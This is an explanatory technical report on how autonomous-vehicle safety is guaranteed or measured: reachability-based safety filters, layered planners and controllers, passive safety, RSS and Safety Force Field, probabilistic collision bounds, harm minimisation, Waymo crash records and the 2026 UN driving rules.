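In the last tests, a person drove a real one-tenth-scale car with a mast that X1's laser scanners could detect. X1 now had to estimate the other car's position and speed from its own sensors. The average speed was about 4 m/s, close to the model car's limit with its mast in a crosswind. When the model car nudged towards X1, X1 swerved gently away. Leung and colleagues call these results preliminary, and tests with a second full-size car were still to come.

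### Why the value fell below zero

$V$ fell below zero in all cases, on the road and in simulation, even with the switching controller. It would never have reached zero if the theory had applied exactly. In one encounter it dropped from about 0.5 metres to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A value of −0.3 means that the cars' outlines would overlap by 30 centimetres if the other driver did everything possible to hit the ego vehicle and the ego vehicle did everything possible to escape. X1 avoided a collision because the other driver, though careless, did not always do the worst thing possible.

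Leung and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the steering. The program that computed the table modelled the ego vehicle as able to set any steering angle instantly. X1's wheels need about 0.9 seconds to turn from straight ahead to full lock, and at 8 m/s the car travels more than seven metres in that time. In the 0.3 seconds or so in which $V$ collapsed, the wheels could turn only about six of the eighteen degrees to full lock. The controller accounted for this limit, but because the table did not, it listed as safe some states from which X1 could not steer away in time.

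Raising the 0.05-metre threshold to start the correction earlier would not have solved this. Borquez describes safety margins of this kind as common but ad hoc, because engineers have to tune them by hand. The threshold would have to be more than 0.5 metres to give the steering enough time, but $V$ is only about 0.5 metres when the two cars are side by side in their lanes. The safety condition would therefore apply from the start, and the ego vehicle could never change lanes, even next to a cooperative driver.

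The table also overestimated how quickly the other car could turn, because the model let that car change the curvature of its path instantly. As a result, the ego vehicle sometimes swerved away from a car that was just staying in its lane. The table was therefore too conservative about the other car and not conservative enough about the ego vehicle, so no single margin can correct both errors.

The obvious remedy is to add the ego vehicle's steering angle and the other car's rate of turn to the state. With nine grid values for each, adding the steering angle alone would increase the computing time from 70 hours to about 26 days, and adding both would increase it to almost eight months. More detailed equations can also increase computing time, even when the number of variables stays the same. An earlier version of the work, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic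 Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018), used simpler equations for the car and computed a table of the same size in about 16 hours, though on a slightly faster processor.

### A planner that steers into a trap

Even a perfect fast controller can't guarantee that a boxed-in car will avoid a collision, because the cars around it may together rule out all of its actions. The planner has to act several seconds earlier to keep the car out of such positions. Leung and colleagues' planner did not use $V$, so it could keep proposing trajectories that the controller would have to correct.

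Wang and colleagues therefore gave both layers the same measure of safety. Their planner updates once a second and chooses between speeding up by 1 m/s, slowing down by 1 m/s, moving left, moving right and carrying on. It searches through sequences of these actions for the one with the highest total reward, where the reward at each step is

$$R_{\text{total}} = 0.9\,R + 0.1\,\min_j V_j$$

$R$ rewards speed and driving in the left-most lane, and penalises collisions. $V_j$ is the value function for the ego vehicle and car $j$. The controller updates 50 times a second and uses the same $V_j$ to restrict steering and acceleration.

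The table in this system covers a three-second horizon, and $V$ measures how far the cars are from breaking the safe distances in Mobileye's RSS rules, not how far they are from a collision. With the published weights, an extra metre of margin ahead or behind counts as much in the planner's objective as driving about 4 m/s faster.

In one example, the ordinary planner squeezed the ego vehicle between two cars on its left, while the planner with the safety term moved it to the right, where the other cars could not trap it. The safety term helps avoid such gaps because they usually leave little margin to at least one of the two cars. It doesn't detect the trap itself, since each $V_j$ involves only one other car.

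Wang and colleagues tested the combinations on a simulated motorway with 100 other cars, in 20 runs of 30 seconds each. They measured the time to collision, which is how long two cars would take to collide if both kept their present speed, and treated three seconds as the minimum safe value. Interventions are the share of samples in which the safety controller stepped in.

| Planner uses $V$ | Controller | Time to collision at least 3 s | Mean speed | Mean acceleration | Interventions |
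|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Tracking only | 50.2% | 28.1 m/s | 0.39 m/s² | none |
| Yes | Tracking only | 95.6% | 22.6 m/s | 0.42 m/s² | none |
| No | Smallest correction | 99.9% | 21.0 m/s | 3.47 m/s² | 63.2% |
| Yes | Smallest correction | 99.9% | 22.0 m/s | 1.15 m/s² | 18.1% |
| No | Switching | 99.6% | 21.1 m/s | 5.94 m/s² | 51.7% |
| Yes | Switching | 100% | 21.9 m/s | 1.27 m/s² | 9.5% |

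Without the safety controller, the planner's safety term still produced most of the improvement in safety, though the car also drove more slowly. With the controller, safety was 99.9 per cent whether or not the planner included the term. Sharing the safety measure between the planner and the controller made driving smoother, since the controller intervened less than a third as often and average acceleration fell by two-thirds. The car also drove slightly faster than with the controller alone.

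The system seems to need the same safety measure in both layers, not just a cautious planner. When Wang and colleagues combined the planner that used $V$ with a controller that followed the original RSS rules, the controller still intervened in 57.5 per cent of samples. They suspect that the two layers' definitions of safety conflicted, so the car kept alternating between the plan and the correction.

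The table also shows that the advantage of small corrections depends on the planner. With the ordinary planner, switching was much rougher than minimal correction. With the planner that used $V$, the two methods were almost equally smooth, and switching intervened half as often, probably because full evasion takes the car well clear of danger while a minimal correction leaves it near the edge of the avoid set. The choice of correction matters much less if the planner seldom brings the car near that set.

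These differences in safety are small. Each row represents ten minutes of driving, so the gap between 99.6 and 99.9 per cent is less than two seconds. The other cars followed standard models of ordinary traffic and never tried to cause a collision, so the test didn't check the guarantee against the worst case. With both layers using $V$ and the smallest correction, the car still spent about three of the 600 seconds in states where braking alone could not have prevented a collision.

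### Learned value functions

A neural network can replace the table when the state has too many variables for a grid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the network begins with arbitrary values and training adjusts them to satisfy the recursion for $V$ as closely as possible in the states the system visits.

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, used a learned value function on a full-size electric car driven close to the limit of its grip. Their model uses the remedy Leung and colleagues had proposed, making the steering angle and driving force part of the state and letting the controller choose how quickly to change them. The network also receives the grip of the road and the shape of the track edges for the next 254 metres. Describing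 the edges alone takes more than a thousand numbers, far too many to compute the value function on a grid.

The filter also starts to act more gradually. The Stanford controller does nothing until $V$ falls to 0.05 metres and then doesn't let it fall at all. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a newer approach, which lets $V$ fall while the vehicle is far from danger. In Sahin and colleagues' version, the condition for a step of length $\Delta t$ is

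$$V(x_{\text{next}}) \ge \max\{(1 - 3\Delta t)\,V(x),\, 0\}$$

With a margin of one metre, $V$ may fall by up to three metres per second, but with a margin of ten centimetres it may fall by only 0.3. At each step, the filter tests 129 possible commands and applies the one closest to the driver's that meets the condition. If none does, a learned recovery policy takes over. (*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes the same move from abrupt switching to minimal steering in filters for robots.)

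Sahin and colleagues tested a safety filter by asking a professional driver to try to leave a marked corridor on a closed, dry test area. The car reached 20.8 m/s and accelerations of about 1 g, and its centre stayed inside the corridor in every session. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time, and near the edge it often steered in the opposite direction to the driver. They also tested it with an autonomous racing controller, using networks trained on different sets of tracks. Average lap times on an oval course differed by only 3.1 per cent, although one network had never been trained on it.

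The filter could still fail when its model of the car was wrong. In simulation with a true friction coefficient of 0.92 (roughly, the maximum grip as a fraction of the car's weight), it kept the car inside the corridor when its assumed value was wrong by up to about 0.1. When the value was 0.2 too high, the car left the corridor in 43 per cent of runs. A value 0.2 too low was almost as bad, at 40 per cent. A filter that underestimates the grip intervenes more often, but its corrections are calculated for a car with less grip than the one it is controlling. On a more slippery road with a true value of 0.72, overestimating the grip was much worse than underestimating it by the same amount, with 73 per cent of runs leaving the corridor against 17 per cent. Tests on the real car covered only errors of up to 0.12, and it stayed within the corridor.

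These tests concern track edges, which don't move, so they provide little evidence about other drivers. Sahin and colleagues also describe their value function as uncertified, because the network only approximates the true one. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, explain that such errors can go in either direction, so in rare arrangements of obstacles a network may label an unsafe state as safe without warning. Their method starts with a set that is too small and enlarges it under an inequality meant to keep it within the true safe set. During training, a program searches for arrangements that break the inequality and adds them to the training data. The strength of the guarantee depends on how thorough that search is.

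### Layers that learn at different speeds

Some researchers train the planner instead, and sometimes the controller too. *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios based on Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combines a learned upper layer with nine conventional controllers that differ only in their target speeds, which range from 0 to 9 m/s. The upper layer picks one controller and keeps it for several steps. The researchers tested the system at an intersection and a roundabout, with traffic replayed from recordings.

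Li and colleagues write that the lower layer guarantees safety because each controller has its own safety constraints. But they warn that a controller with a high target speed can drive aggressively enough to cause collisions, and they rely on the upper layer to choose a suitable controller. Safety therefore depends on a learned choice, unlike in the Stanford system, where the controller applies its condition whatever the planner proposes.

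*Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which both layers learn. Once a second, the upper layer chooses a lane and a target point, and the software draws a smooth path to that point. Ten times a second, the lower layer chooses the steering and acceleration. As in Wang and colleagues' system, both layers use the same measure of risk. If the risk of the path is too high, the upper layer picks a safer alternative. If the risk rises before the next plan is due, the lower layer moves its command towards that of a cautious conventional controller and can call for a new plan early.

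The safety mechanism reduced the collision rate from 0.07 to 0.03 per cent in simulated motorway traffic, with almost no change in the average speed of about 12.6 m/s. On recorded German traffic, it reduced the rate from 0.05 to 0.02 per cent. A learning agent with no layers had a lower collision rate in the simulation, 0.01 per cent, but it averaged only 8.9 m/s and rarely changed lanes.

Each test had only 100 runs, so these percentages can't be shares of runs. If they are shares of the control steps, 0.03 per cent means one collision every five or six minutes of driving, which is still far too many. The risk measure doesn't guarantee safety either. It averages over points along the path, so many harmless points can hide a very dangerous one, and it doesn't consider the worst that other drivers could do.

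Language models have widened the speed gap between layers. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) uses one as a slow planner that commits to a forecast, with conditions for its validity, for about four seconds. A fast supervisor checks these conditions at every step. If a condition fails, the situation drifts too far from the forecast, or the time runs out, the supervisor applies a simple fallback and requests a new plan. This prevents the vehicle from following an outdated plan, but it doesn't prove that the fallback will avoid a collision from the state where it starts.

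*ASSCG* (2026) instead examines when a fast learned planner should consult a slow language model. Its gate, which makes that decision, improved driving scores on two standard benchmarks with fewer or better-timed calls to the language model. According to the paper, the experiments don't prove that driving always needs a language model's reasoning.

### Separate safety layers in production

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends that safety functions keep an independent monitor that can override the other layers. It also says that a precise estimate of an old state can be less useful than a rough estimate of the present one.

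Commercial systems now have comparable arrangements. Waymo's onboard layer checks each trajectory that the learned planner generates. NVIDIA sells driving software with two complete stacks, or sets of programs. An end-to-end AI stack handles complex situations, and a safety-certified stack has its own perception and planning. In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the full system.

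The Stanford controller looks up $V$ for the state it receives, so if perception misses a car, it looks up the value for the wrong situation. A second stack with its own perception may still detect the car. This helps only when the two stacks make different mistakes, and both would miss a car hidden from all the sensors.

It is less clear how much of the slow reasoning happens in the vehicle. According to NVIDIA's product page, Alpamayo, a model that explains its driving decisions in words, runs in the end-to-end stack. NVIDIA's technical summary instead calls the models "cloud-side teacher models", which suggests that they train smaller networks for use in cars. NVIDIA's descriptions give no update rates for either stack and do not define which behaviours of other drivers the safety checks cover, so the stacks can't be compared directly with the 3 Hz planner and 100 Hz controller at Stanford.

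## Guarantees weaker than the absence of any collision

Nobody can guarantee that there will be no collisions in mixed traffic, because a driver who keeps no escape manoeuvre ready can hit a vehicle that does. Fraichard's motto here is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." Engineers have proposed weaker guarantees about the vehicle's speed at impact, its part in causing the collision, the probability of a collision, or the harm.

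### Being at rest when a collision happens

*Passive safety* means that if a collision happens, the ego vehicle is at rest. If $v_k$ is its speed at step $k$, an action guarantees passive safety over $T$ steps if

$$\exists \pi \;\; \forall d \in D_T \;\; \forall k \le T : \; x_k \in C \Rightarrow v_k = 0$$

This guarantee requires enough free space for the vehicle to stop before anyone can reach it. A vehicle that travels at 5 m/s, responds in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² stops after about 0.7 seconds and 2.1 metres. A person who can run at 3 m/s could come 2.2 metres closer in that time, so the vehicle has to react when they are still 4.2 metres apart. Where the person could be after the vehicle stops doesn't matter, so the person's forward reachable set has little time to grow.

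Fraichard gives two reasons to want this guarantee. A vehicle can meet it with a limited view and without knowing what others intend. And if everyone met it, there would be no collisions, because two vehicles at rest can't run into each other.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved guarantees of this kind with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. They model the robot and its surroundings as a *hybrid program*, in which the controller makes decisions at separate moments and differential equations describe the motion in between. An unknown value can be any number within a given bound, so an acceleration, for example, can be anything up to $A$. The theorem states that if the robot starts in a suitable state, every possible run of the program satisfies the safety condition, however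 often the control loop repeats.

The bounds stay in the proof as symbols, so a single proof covers every top speed and every response time. An engineer who fits a better sensor changes a number in the formula and usually doesn't need a new proof. Mitsch and colleagues also allow for bounded errors in the sensors and actuators. They proved four kinds of safety:

- *Static safety*: the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.
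- *Passive safety*: the robot is never moving when it collides with anything. Obstacles may move in any way they like, up to a known top speed.
- *Passive friendly safety*: the robot also leaves the others enough room to avoid it.
- *Passive orientation safety*: the robot is responsible only for part of its surroundings, such as the front and sides. Anyone who hits it from behind is responsible for that collision.

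A robot that never moves has all four. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved that their controllers can reach waypoints and get across intersections.

Passive friendly safety can require much more space than passive safety. Suppose a cyclist may be riding towards the same vehicle at 6 m/s, takes a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s². The vehicle has to react at a distance of 6.4 metres for passive safety, but at 18.4 metres for passive friendly safety, because the cyclist needs another 12 metres to stop.

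### A car that stops on a motorway

An autonomous car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in its lane after 56 metres. A driver following 40 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard. That driver needs 101 metres to stop but has only 96, and hits the stationary car at about 9 m/s. The autonomous car satisfies passive safety because it was stationary when it was hit, even though the collision could injure its occupants.

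Passive friendly safety would have ruled out such hard braking. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 75 metres, and the driver behind stops about 14 metres short of it. This is almost 19 metres longer than the harder stop, so the software has to start braking sooner.

In fog, a driver who arrives later may not see the stationary car in time, even if it stopped gently. Passive friendly safety then forbids stopping in that lane, unless $D$ assumes that drivers slow down enough to stop within the distance they can see, which many drivers don't do.

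It is also hard to ensure that the car stops in time. In Mitsch and colleagues' model, an obstacle can change direction instantly. With a response time of 0.1 seconds, the car needs 3.85 seconds and 59 metres to stop from 30 m/s. An obstacle with the same top speed could travel 116 metres towards it in that time, so the car would need 175 metres of empty road ahead. Nistér and colleagues therefore reject the requirement to stop in time for cars on congested motorways. The requirement suits a delivery robot on a pavement much better.

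### Not causing the collision

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, is designed to guarantee that the vehicle never causes an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base it on the legal *duty of care*, which requires people to take reasonable care when they could harm others. They argue that no driver can allow for the extreme worst case, and that forbidding a car from ever being surrounded by other cars would in effect keep it off the road.

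They formalise five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

On a single-lane road, the situation is *dangerous* if the gap is shorter than the safe distance from the formula given earlier. The car behind must then make a *proper response*. During its response time, it may accelerate only up to a set limit. After that, it must brake at a set rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must not start again.

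The proof that such a car never hits the one in front is by induction. The car sets off when the gap is safe. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes dangerous, and at that moment the car still has exactly the distance it needs for a proper response. The response therefore ends without a collision, when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If the car has stopped, it waits until the gap is safe, and the argument starts again. If all drivers respond properly and stay within the assumed limits, no car on this road ever hits another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia", and extend the rules to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views.

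The software can work out the proper response to each neighbour separately. Each response sets an upper limit on acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest. This would fail if the rules also told a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, because the car in front might be braking. The rules for a single lane therefore leave it to the approaching driver to avoid hitting the car ahead.

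The guarantee in NVIDIA's Safety Force Field is that the vehicle will not contribute to an unsafe situation. Nistér and colleagues assign every road user a *safety procedure*, such as braking firmly and ending any sideways movement. A road user's *claimed set* contains all the places it could occupy, and when, if it braked at least that firmly, up to the physical limit. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must begin their safety procedures or do something that reduces the overlap at least as well.

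Suppose two cars approach each other, each at 10 m/s, and their safety procedure is to brake at 5 m/s². Each needs 10 metres to stop, so both must brake when they are 20 metres apart, but not before. When one car follows another, only the follower has to act, since braking by the car in front wouldn't help.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two claimed sets come to overlap. Both road users must have begun their safety procedures before that moment. A claimed set can't expand during a safety procedure, so sets that were separate beforehand could not have come to overlap. A child may not notice cars, so the child's safety procedure can be defined as running in any direction as fast as possible. The claimed set is then the child's whole forward reachable set.

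The two methods can differ in slow, dense traffic. A car that wants to join a full lane has to push in diagonally, and for a while it lacks both lengthwise and sideways clearance from the car behind. Nistér and colleagues argue that a method with separate margins for the two directions can't allow this, while theirs can. They don't name RSS, but RSS defines lengthwise and sideways distances separately.

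### Objections to a promise about blame

The proofs depend on numbers that someone has to choose. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 m/s with a response time of 0.1 seconds needed a gap of about 62 metres, assuming that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 11 metres less, and the car behind, which brakes at 4 m/s², could hit it at more than 9 m/s.

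Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the proof fails in such a case. A higher limit would cover more cars but lengthen the gap. With no limit, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep 118 metres away. They want regulators to choose the values, because these determine what all drivers may assume about each other. The choice would then be public, but the car in front could still exceed the chosen limit.

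A second objection is that other drivers break the rules. If 10 per cent of cars follow them and cars meet at random, both cars follow them in only 1 per cent of encounters. Even if 90 per cent of cars do, both follow them in only 81 per cent. In all other encounters, the guarantee covers only collisions that the ego vehicle would cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the vehicle should also compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, which is the purpose of the fifth rule. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* explains that the vehicle may even break traffic rules to do so. If something suddenly appears in its path, it must swerve into the next lane, provided this doesn't cause another collision.

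That proviso leads to the most serious objection, which is that a vehicle can avoid blame without minimising harm. Suppose a lorry drifts into the ego vehicle's lane, and the only way to avoid a fatal crash is to scrape along a row of empty parked cars. The fifth rule doesn't require the ego vehicle to swerve, because that would cause a second accident. It would therefore satisfy the guarantee by staying in its lane, even though swerving would have done no more than dent some doors.

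Nistér and colleagues also distrust improvised escapes, because these can endanger others in ways that are hard to predict. They let a vehicle swerve away from one dangerous neighbour, but require it to brake and follow the road if it has dangerous neighbours on both sides. This is a reasonable default in traffic, though it doesn't resolve the case of the parked cars. They present their rule as the minimum everyone must do to make collisions impossible, and consider it reasonable to ask for more.

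### Limiting the probability of a collision

Another way to weaken the promise is to accept a small chance of collision. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, replace the yes-or-no test for an inevitable collision state with a number. Let $p_i(k,u)$ be the probability that the robot, on trajectory $u$, does not hit person $i$ during time interval $k$. The *probabilistic collision state* value of a state $s$ is

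$$\text{PCS}(s) = 1 - \max_u \prod_k \min_i \, p_i(k,u)$$

In each interval, the formula considers only the person who is most likely to be hit. It multiplies the probabilities of avoiding that person over all the intervals and picks the trajectory with the highest product. The PCS is 1 minus this product. For example, if the best trajectory has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 in two intervals and no risk afterwards, the PCS is $1 - 0.855$, or 14.5 per cent. A PCS of 1 corresponds to an inevitable collision state. A robot that has to cross a crowd can accept states with a PCS below some threshold instead of standing still.

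The formula counts only the most dangerous person, so it can understate the risk. If three people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of colliding with the robot in the same interval, the total risk is 27 per cent, but the formula gives 10. Althoff and colleagues describe the value as a lower bound, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. Their software can also overstate the risk, because it tries only a limited number of braking manoeuvres and can miss a better escape, so the computed number is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

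In the model, some people ignore the robot and others try to avoid it with varying effort, but nobody is hostile. Under that assumption, it is cautious to treat everyone as ignoring the robot.

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, do give an upper bound. Their learning agent turns at an intersection without signs or signals, and a filter blocks any action for which the predicted regions of the ego vehicle and another car overlap. Each region extends a certain number of standard deviations, $\kappa$, from the expected path. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, a car leaves this region with a probability of at most $1/\kappa^2$. Isele and colleagues halve this, because a car that is further away than predicted does no harm. They then add up the probabilities for $m$ cars and require the total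 to be below the permitted risk $\delta$:

$$\frac{m}{2\kappa^2} < \delta$$

For five cars and a risk of 1 per cent, the regions have to extend almost 16 standard deviations. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about three would do, but Isele and colleagues bound the largest error along a whole trajectory, which isn't normally distributed. (Halving the bound is valid only if errors in both directions are equally likely. Without that assumption, the one-sided bound is $1/(1+\kappa^2)$, almost twice as large.)

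The bound on the probability of collision assumes that other drivers' behaviour follows a distribution and is not adversarial. In one example, a car's position has a standard deviation of 5 metres, which combines 4 metres from the driver's own control with 3 metres from noise. The margin is 15 metres, and the example assumes that a driver in danger will steer or brake to gain another 8. Noise would then have to account for 23 metres, or 7.7 of its standard deviations, and the bound is under 1 per cent. If the driver instead moves 8 metres closer, noise need account for only 7 metres, and the bound rises to about 9 per cent.

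Isele and colleagues trained their agents on 20,000 simulated turns and reported no collisions. They also tested a trained agent on a real car at a T-junction in California. The simulated drivers followed a standard traffic model, so the simulation didn't include hostile drivers.

Probabilistic methods can provide formal guarantees, because the inequality above is a theorem. Fraichard's objection that they can only minimise risk is therefore too strong. But nobody has proved that the drivers at a particular junction follow the assumed distribution. RSS has the same weakness, since nobody has proved that the car in front can't brake harder than its assumed limit.

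### Minimising harm

A vehicle that can't avoid a crash may still be able to choose how to crash. For such cases, Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, considers a simple rule, which is to choose the trajectory $X$ with the lowest expected severity:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\, P(x \mid X)$$

Here $x$ is a possible outcome, $P(x \mid X)$ is its probability on that trajectory and $s(x)$ is its severity.

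In his example, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which will certainly cause a severe crash involving only the car. It can hit the bus head-on, which will cause a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past, which will end in a severe crash unless the bus driver corrects in time, and the driver is unlikely to do so.

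An invented example shows how much depends on $s$. Suppose the car carries one person, whose injuries count as 100 points in a severe crash and 40 in a moderate one. The bus carries twenty people, who would each suffer a slight injury in either collision, and it has a 10 per cent chance of moving out of the way if the car tries to squeeze past.

| Choice | Expected harm if a slight injury counts 2 points | If it counts 4 points |
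|---|---|---|
| Drive off the bridge | 100 | 100 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 80 | 120 |
| Try to squeeze past | 126 | 162 |

On the same road, the car hits the bus if a slight injury counts for 2 points, but drives off the bridge with its passenger if it counts for 4. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severity function the hardest part morally, since the function puts death, injury and damage on a single scale. Programmers have to make this decision months or years in advance, whereas a human driver makes it in the moment.

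Minimising expected harm is a rule for choosing an action, and it doesn't by itself limit how bad a crash can be. A guarantee would limit severity for every behaviour in $D$. When the obstacle could move left or right, braking at 24 metres gave such a guarantee, because the impact would be at 4 m/s whichever way the obstacle went. Passive safety limits only the ego vehicle's speed, so it doesn't limit the harm if another road user hits it at 30 m/s.

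### What a driving record can show

Manufacturers can also measure safety by counting crashes rather than by mathematical proof. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse, and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. These figures include crashes regardless of who was to blame, so they also measure harm from crashes the car did not cause, which RSS leaves out.

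The rarer a type of crash is, the more miles a fleet must drive to provide enough evidence about it. If a type of crash happens once in $M$ miles on average, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-n/M}$, which falls below 1 per cent when $n$ exceeds about $4.6M$. Goodall cites an estimate of one vehicle in a fatal crash for every 65 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that its rate of fatal crashes is lower than that of human drivers. Crashes with injuries are much more common, so 270 million miles provides a lot of evidence about them.

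Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a far more demanding standard of one death in a billion hours of driving, which they consider a thousand times better than human drivers. They estimate that checking this would take 30 billion miles, more than a hundred times Waymo's total, and say the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, makes the milder point that the software and vehicles keep changing, so the record partly describes a system that no longer exists. Starting from zero after every change seems too strict, since most of the system stays the same, but it is unclear how much evidence the old miles provide about the new system.

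Simulation doesn't solve this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can accurately predict one planner's accident rate and still be wrong about the next planner's. The new planner may occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulated drivers may not react as people would.

Independent researchers have also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study by the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

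The size of the benefit is less certain. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. The overall figure therefore depends on where the cars drive. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, writes that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

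An average also gives little information about particular situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It said that there had been no injuries or collisions.

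Waymo had already paused these rides in May after similar incidents, made corrections and brought them back from late July, but the cars kept entering construction zones. This is compatible with an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, because construction closures make up a tiny share of the 270 million miles.

A proof of collision avoidance might not have prevented it either, because a car can keep a safe distance from every cone and worker while driving along a closed lane. To rule this out, engineers would have to include the closed lane in $C$, and the perception system would have to detect the closure.

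### The dispute over proofs that rest on a model

Mitsch and colleagues compare what tests, simulations and proofs can establish. Tests and simulations can reveal faults but can't show that there are none, because they cover a finite number of cases. A proof covers every case in the model, usually infinitely many, but can't show that the model is realistic, whereas a road test uses the real brakes and needs no model of them.

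Critics can therefore say that a proof moves the uncertainty from the software into the assumptions. Mitsch and colleagues partly accept this, saying that their proof reduces the robot's safety to the question of whether the model is right. They also derive a monitor that checks, while the robot runs, whether its controller's decisions comply with the verified ones. Monitoring can also show that the world has departed from the model, but if a car in front brakes harder than the model allows, the warning may come too late.

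*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an online essay, proposes that engineers prove the basic software is sound and that, given correct sensor data, the car does only what RSS permits. They would then measure how often the sensors fail. This would give a proven limit on risk rather than a proof that no collision can happen.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had a similar plan for sensors. If two independent sensing systems each miss a danger once in about 30,000 hours, both will miss it in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Checking each system against roughly 100,000 hours of recordings is practical. But if a single cause, such as heavy spray, blinds both systems once in a million hours, the true failure rate is a thousand times higher than the target. So this plan also depends on an assumption, the independence of the two systems, that can't be proved and can only be tested with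 data from the road.

### What regulators require

Regulators have not adopted any of these guarantees as the test for approval. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the January draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver."

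To show this, a manufacturer must submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with claims and evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity" and notes that the draft prescribes no single performance measure. The evidence must include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and manufacturers must report significant safety events after the vehicles go on sale.

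A proof of RSS or passive safety could support one claim in a safety case, but the manufacturer would still have to justify the proof's assumptions. A driving record could support another claim, but most published comparisons are with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a system could be safer than their average and still less safe than a competent and careful driver.

The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They consist of two legal texts, a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own law and a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Countries under the UN regulation have six months from 30 July to object, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

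The European Union already had a similar test. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), last consolidated in March 2026, requires fully automated vehicles to be free of unreasonable safety risks. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that China has finished drafting its own binding standard, which was going through approval in June. The standard sets clearer minimum levels of safety for different degrees of automation and includes standardised test scenarios.

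IEEE's standard on assumptions, with its 2025 amendment, comes closest to the proofs because it names the quantities a developer must bound, but it doesn't require a proof that uses them. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology."
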